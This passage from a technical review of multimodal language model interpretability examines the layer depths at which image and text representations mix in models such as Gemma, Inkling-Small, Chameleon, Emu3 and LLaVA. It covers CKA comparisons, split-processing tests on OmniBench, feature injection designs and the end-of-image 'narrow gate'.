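In Gemma, CKA stayed close to 1 until layer 12, a relative depth of 0.25, and then dropped rapidly. In Inkling-Small, the image states hardly changed with the text until layer 10 and changed only slightly in later layers. Some text must come before the image in this model too, because a causal mask would otherwise prevent the text from affecting the image states.

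CKA can miss some effects of the text because it subtracts the average state, which removes any vector that a caption adds equally to every image's state. For the mismatched captions, Harwath and colleagues also averaged each photograph's states over 60 captions. If the effects of different captions are unrelated, this averaging shrinks them by a factor of $\sqrt{60}$, or nearly 8. The comparison with a single matching caption avoids this averaging and gave the same result for Gemma's early layers.

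The text seems to have little effect on Gemma's image tokens even in the one layer in six that attends to the whole sequence, since CKA remained high there too. The other five attend only to nearby tokens, which could also limit the text's effect.

### Combining separately processed inputs

A second experiment tested whether the models' answers depend on any exchange between image and text in these early layers. Harwath and colleagues used OmniBench, whose 1,142 questions each come with an image and a sound clip and are meant to require both. They ran the question, the image and the sound through the first layers in three separate passes. In each pass, padding replaced the other two inputs so that every token kept its position. They then joined the three sets of states at a chosen layer and ran the remaining layers as usual.

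Gemma normally scores 40.4% on this test and Inkling-Small 43.8%, while guessing gives 25%. Both models kept roughly their normal scores when the inputs were joined at any layer up to 12. Joining them later lowered accuracy, eventually to chance for Gemma and about 37% for Inkling-Small.

This test is better evidence for a separate early phase than CKA, because it measures the effect on answers. But it could miss a small benefit from earlier exchange, because a score of 40% on 1,142 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points and Gemma's normal score is only 15 points above chance. The 37% for Inkling-Small is hard to interpret without knowing how well the model does with the question alone.

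The drop in Inkling-Small is surprising because its image and audio states hardly respond to the other inputs. Harwath and colleagues therefore compared the model's states when it processed the inputs together with its states when it processed them separately. The states at the image, audio and question tokens were similar at all depths, but those at the boundary tokens between these segments diverged sharply after layer 12. Harwath and colleagues suggest that Inkling-Small stores the combined information mainly at these boundary tokens. Blocking attention to these tokens would show whether the model's answers depend on that information.

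In Gemma's layout, the question comes before the image, so image information can't reach the question tokens. This rules out the route through the text that the knockout experiments found in LLaVA. Instead, the image tokens start to receive information from the text at about layer 12, and later positions can combine any image and text information that is still separate. Image and text therefore still begin to mix long before the middle of the network, but some of the information moves from text to image.

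### How much the early layers replace an encoder

Harwath and colleagues also used Gemma's image states from layer 10, which gave the best overall results of the first 12 layers, for ten image classification and clustering tasks. The average score was 58.4, compared with 73.6 for SigLIP2-base and 70.1 for DINOv2-base, two dedicated vision encoders. Gemma did about as well as these encoders at classifying satellite images, but scored only 53.7 on pet breeds, where both encoders scored over 92. If Gemma's implicit encoder ends around layer 12, its output is less useful for fine distinctions than a dedicated encoder's. Breed information might become easier to read in later layers, which this test did not cover.

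Comparing Gemma directly with LLaVA can't show what removing the encoder changes, because the models differ in too many other ways. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained two series of 11 models with matching backbones and training data. One series used a SigLIP 2 encoder, while the other received projected image patches directly. Without an encoder, the image states diverged from their inputs at much earlier layers. The text states changed in almost the same way in both series.

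This is good evidence that the early layers do more image processing when no encoder has done it first, though the two series also differed in their attention masks. In the encoder-free models, image tokens could attend to one another in both directions, while the encoder-based models used a causal mask throughout. The mask probably had little effect on performance, because encoder-free models with a causal mask needed only about 1% more computation to reach the same loss on multimodal data. It may have had a larger effect on how quickly the image states changed. The length of the input vectors could matter too, as it did in LLaVA.

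The same experiments suggest how an encoder-free model learns to use images. The training loss covers only the prediction of text tokens, so image tokens receive a training signal only when text tokens attend to them. The loss on multimodal data fell slowly at first, then sharply. In the 8B model, the share of attention going to image tokens at layer 12 rose from 0.217 before the sharp drop to 0.645 after it. Chen, Ni and colleagues hypothesise that text tokens attend little to the image until its states become useful, and that the resulting attention then speeds up learning. In the encoder-based model, attention to the image was high both early and late in training.

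### Supplying image features to many layers

Gemma places image tokens in the input sequence, where each layer can change them. Other models keep image features outside the sequence and supply them to the text tokens at many layers. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches using the same training data, vision encoder and backbones.

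In one of their injection designs, every layer $\ell$ has its own connector, which converts the encoder's output into a set of image features $\tilde Z^{\ell}$. The attention module then computes

$$h'_{\ell}=\mathrm{Attn}\big(h_{\ell},\,[\tilde Z^{\ell};h_{\ell}],\,[\tilde Z^{\ell};h_{\ell}]\big)$$

where $h_\ell$ contains the text states and the three arguments provide the queries, keys and values. The text can attend to the image features, but the features have no queries, so they can't attend to the text or to one another. They also bypass the feed-forward modules. Another injection design adds separate cross-attention blocks with learned gates that control how much image information enters.

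The analysis of hidden states used models with a 0.5B backbone and computed CKA between the layers of each model. Image tokens in the input sequence changed smoothly with depth, mostly in the later layers, while text tokens changed most in the early layers. Injected image features changed abruptly from one layer to the next. In a three-dimensional projection, the image tokens in the input gradually moved into the same region as the text tokens by the final layers, while the injected features stayed apart from the text at every depth.

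The separation results largely from the design, because nothing in the backbone can move the injected features closer to the text. A three-dimensional projection also mainly shows what distinguishes all image states from all text states, so, like raw cosine similarity, it could hide content that an image feature shares with a particular word.

On most benchmarks, the attention-only injection design came close to the model with image tokens in the input, but it fell further behind on video and on reading text. The gated design did clearly worse overall. Models can therefore answer many questions about images without the image states becoming similar to text states. The comparison may understate how well injection can perform, because it requires less computation per pass through the data and all models trained for the same number of passes.

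Attention to the image was also distributed similarly across layers in the attention-only design and the model with image tokens in the input. On general tasks, generated tokens attended to the image mostly in shallow layers. On text-reading tasks, they also attended to it strongly in the middle and deep layers. Since the backbone doesn't process injected features in stages, this pattern can't depend on such processing and more likely comes from the text states and the task.

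Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues went beyond attention weights by removing the finest spatial detail from the image states in one of four groups of layers at a time. In the model with image tokens in its input, performance fell most when they filtered either of the two middle groups, especially on charts and text reading. The injection designs lost much less, partly because they supply the next unfiltered layer with fresh features that still have their detail. Filtering the earliest layers did less harm to the model with image tokens in its input, which suggests that its middle layers build up some of the detail needed for reading.

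### Models that also produce images

*The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) studied Chameleon and Emu3, two models trained from scratch to generate both images and text. Both represent images with discrete codes for local visual detail instead of features from an encoder trained to match images with captions. The four comparison models, LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U, start from a text-trained backbone. Of these, only Janus and VILA-U can produce images as well as text.

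In Chameleon, the median cosine similarity between image and text states stayed below 0.10 at all depths. In Emu3, it fell from about 0.2 in the first layers to 0 in the last, while in LLaVA-OneVision it rose from 0.2 to 0.5. When Serra and colleagues grouped the states into clusters, every cluster in Chameleon and Emu3 contained only image states or only text states. In the late layers of the other models, some clusters contained both.

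This is consistent with Wu, Yu and colleagues' finding that Chameleon's image states are closer to matching captions than to unrelated ones, because their test compared only relative closeness. Chameleon may represent some of the same content for images and text even though the two kinds of state lie far apart.

Much of the image content reaches the text through the end-of-image token, a marker placed directly after the image. Serra and colleagues blocked attention from the text to this token or to all the image tokens before it. The table shows some of the results on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, and MS-COCO, which tests captioning.

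| Model | Test | No block | End-of-image token blocked | Image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | VQAv2 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Chameleon-7B | MS-COCO | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3 | VQAv2 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Emu3 | MS-COCO | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | VQAv2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | MS-COCO | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

Blocking the end-of-image token harms Chameleon's performance more than blocking all the image tokens together. The same is true of Emu3 on captions, but on VQAv2 blocking the image tokens does more harm. Serra and colleagues say the end-of-image token dominates in both models, but their table doesn't support this for Emu3 on VQAv2, so "narrow gate" describes Chameleon better than Emu3.

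The score of 0.00 for LLaVA-OneVision is suspiciously low, because even a model without access to the image should get some answers right by guessing, as LLaVA-1.5-7B does on GQA. The block may have prevented the model from producing usable answers, in which case the score exaggerates how much image content the block removed. The small effect of blocking the end-of-image token is more reliable evidence that LLaVA-OneVision doesn't depend on that token.

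Patching shows by which layer the end-of-image token has collected the image content. Serra and colleagues replaced this token's state for a photograph of one animal with its state for a photograph of another species. After a patch in an early layer, the original image tokens could still overwrite the new content in later layers. The effect of patching rose sharply after a relative depth of about 0.3. At the peak, patching made the other species more probable than the original in about 90% of cases for Chameleon and 75% for Emu3. It had no measurable effect in LLaVA-OneVision.

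By then, the end-of-image token carries much of the information that the ordinary image tokens carry in LLaVA. In Chameleon and Emu3, the ordinary image tokens identified the animal best in the early layers and gradually lost this information after layer 10. This fits the training objective, which requires these models to predict image codes at the image positions. They may use the later layers to prepare those predictions.

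Serra and colleagues propose that three factors together produce the gate: generating images as well as text, training from scratch, and image codes that describe local detail. Janus and VILA-U show that generating images isn't enough. The role of the other two is less certain, because Chameleon and Emu3 have both. Inkling-Small, which also builds its image tokens from small patches of pixels, may have something like the gate at its boundary tokens. However, Harwath and colleagues only compared states there and didn't block or patch them.

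The gate doesn't seem to be essential to this kind of model. When Serra and colleagues fine-tuned a model with the end-of-image token hidden from the text, it learned to pass image content through other tokens and recovered most of the lost performance. The positions through which image content reaches the text therefore depend on training as well as architecture.

### Learning text before images

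*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) varied the training history while keeping the architecture the same. Its models had 16 layers, with separate feed-forward modules for image and text tokens. They first trained on between 0 and 800 billion tokens of text, then on 200 billion tokens split equally between text and images. The longer the text-only phase, the less the text tokens attended to the image, particularly in the middle and deep layers. The feed-forward modules for image tokens also produced weaker outputs.

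The paper calls this "vision laziness" and attributes it to reliance on language knowledge learned earlier. If that is right, training on text first may explain some of the decline in attention to the image in the deeper layers of LLaVA-like models. But the model without a text-only phase had seen far fewer tokens overall than the one that began with 800 billion, and its weaker language ability could also have made it attend more to the image. In another experiment, which fixed the total at one trillion tokens, models that were given images later scored lower on visual tasks, but they also saw less image data.

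### Where image and text begin to mix

Image and text begin to mix at fairly similar depths in models with quite different designs. Processing the two separately starts to reduce accuracy after a relative depth of 0.25 in Gemma and 0.29 in Inkling-Small. In Chameleon and Emu3, patching the end-of-image token becomes effective after about 0.3. In the three encoder-based models that Palacios and colleagues tested, skipping layers did the most damage at depths between 0.25 and 0.44. These interventions measure different things, so the close agreement may be partly accidental. Still, neither a vision encoder nor a backbone trained first on text alone seems necessary for mixing to start well before the middle of the network.

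Models without an image encoder also have a separate early phase, but its function is different. In encoder-based models such as LLaVA, the image tokens can skip the first few layers with little loss. In Gemma, which has no encoder, those layers have to turn raw patches into a usable representation of the image. Models that inject image features from an encoder into every layer have no early image phase in the backbone. The text can still use the image more at some depths than at others, as it does in the middle layers of Llama-3.2-Vision-90B.

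The convergence of image and text states in the late layers is much less general. It occurs in models that place encoder output in the input sequence, but Chameleon, Emu3 and models with injected features answer questions without it. Gemma's prompt layout also shows that information doesn't have to move from the image to the question before it reaches the answer.

The similar starting depth may depend more on text than on images. Even an encoder-free model has to detokenize the text, and Chen, Ni and colleagues found that text states develop almost identically with and without an encoder. The question may not be ready to combine with the image until detokenization is done. Applying the OmniBench procedure to their matched models, with questions about images alone, would test this. If image and text begin to mix at the same layer in both series, preparing the text probably sets the depth.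 If mixing begins later without an encoder, the image processing in the early layers must be delaying it.
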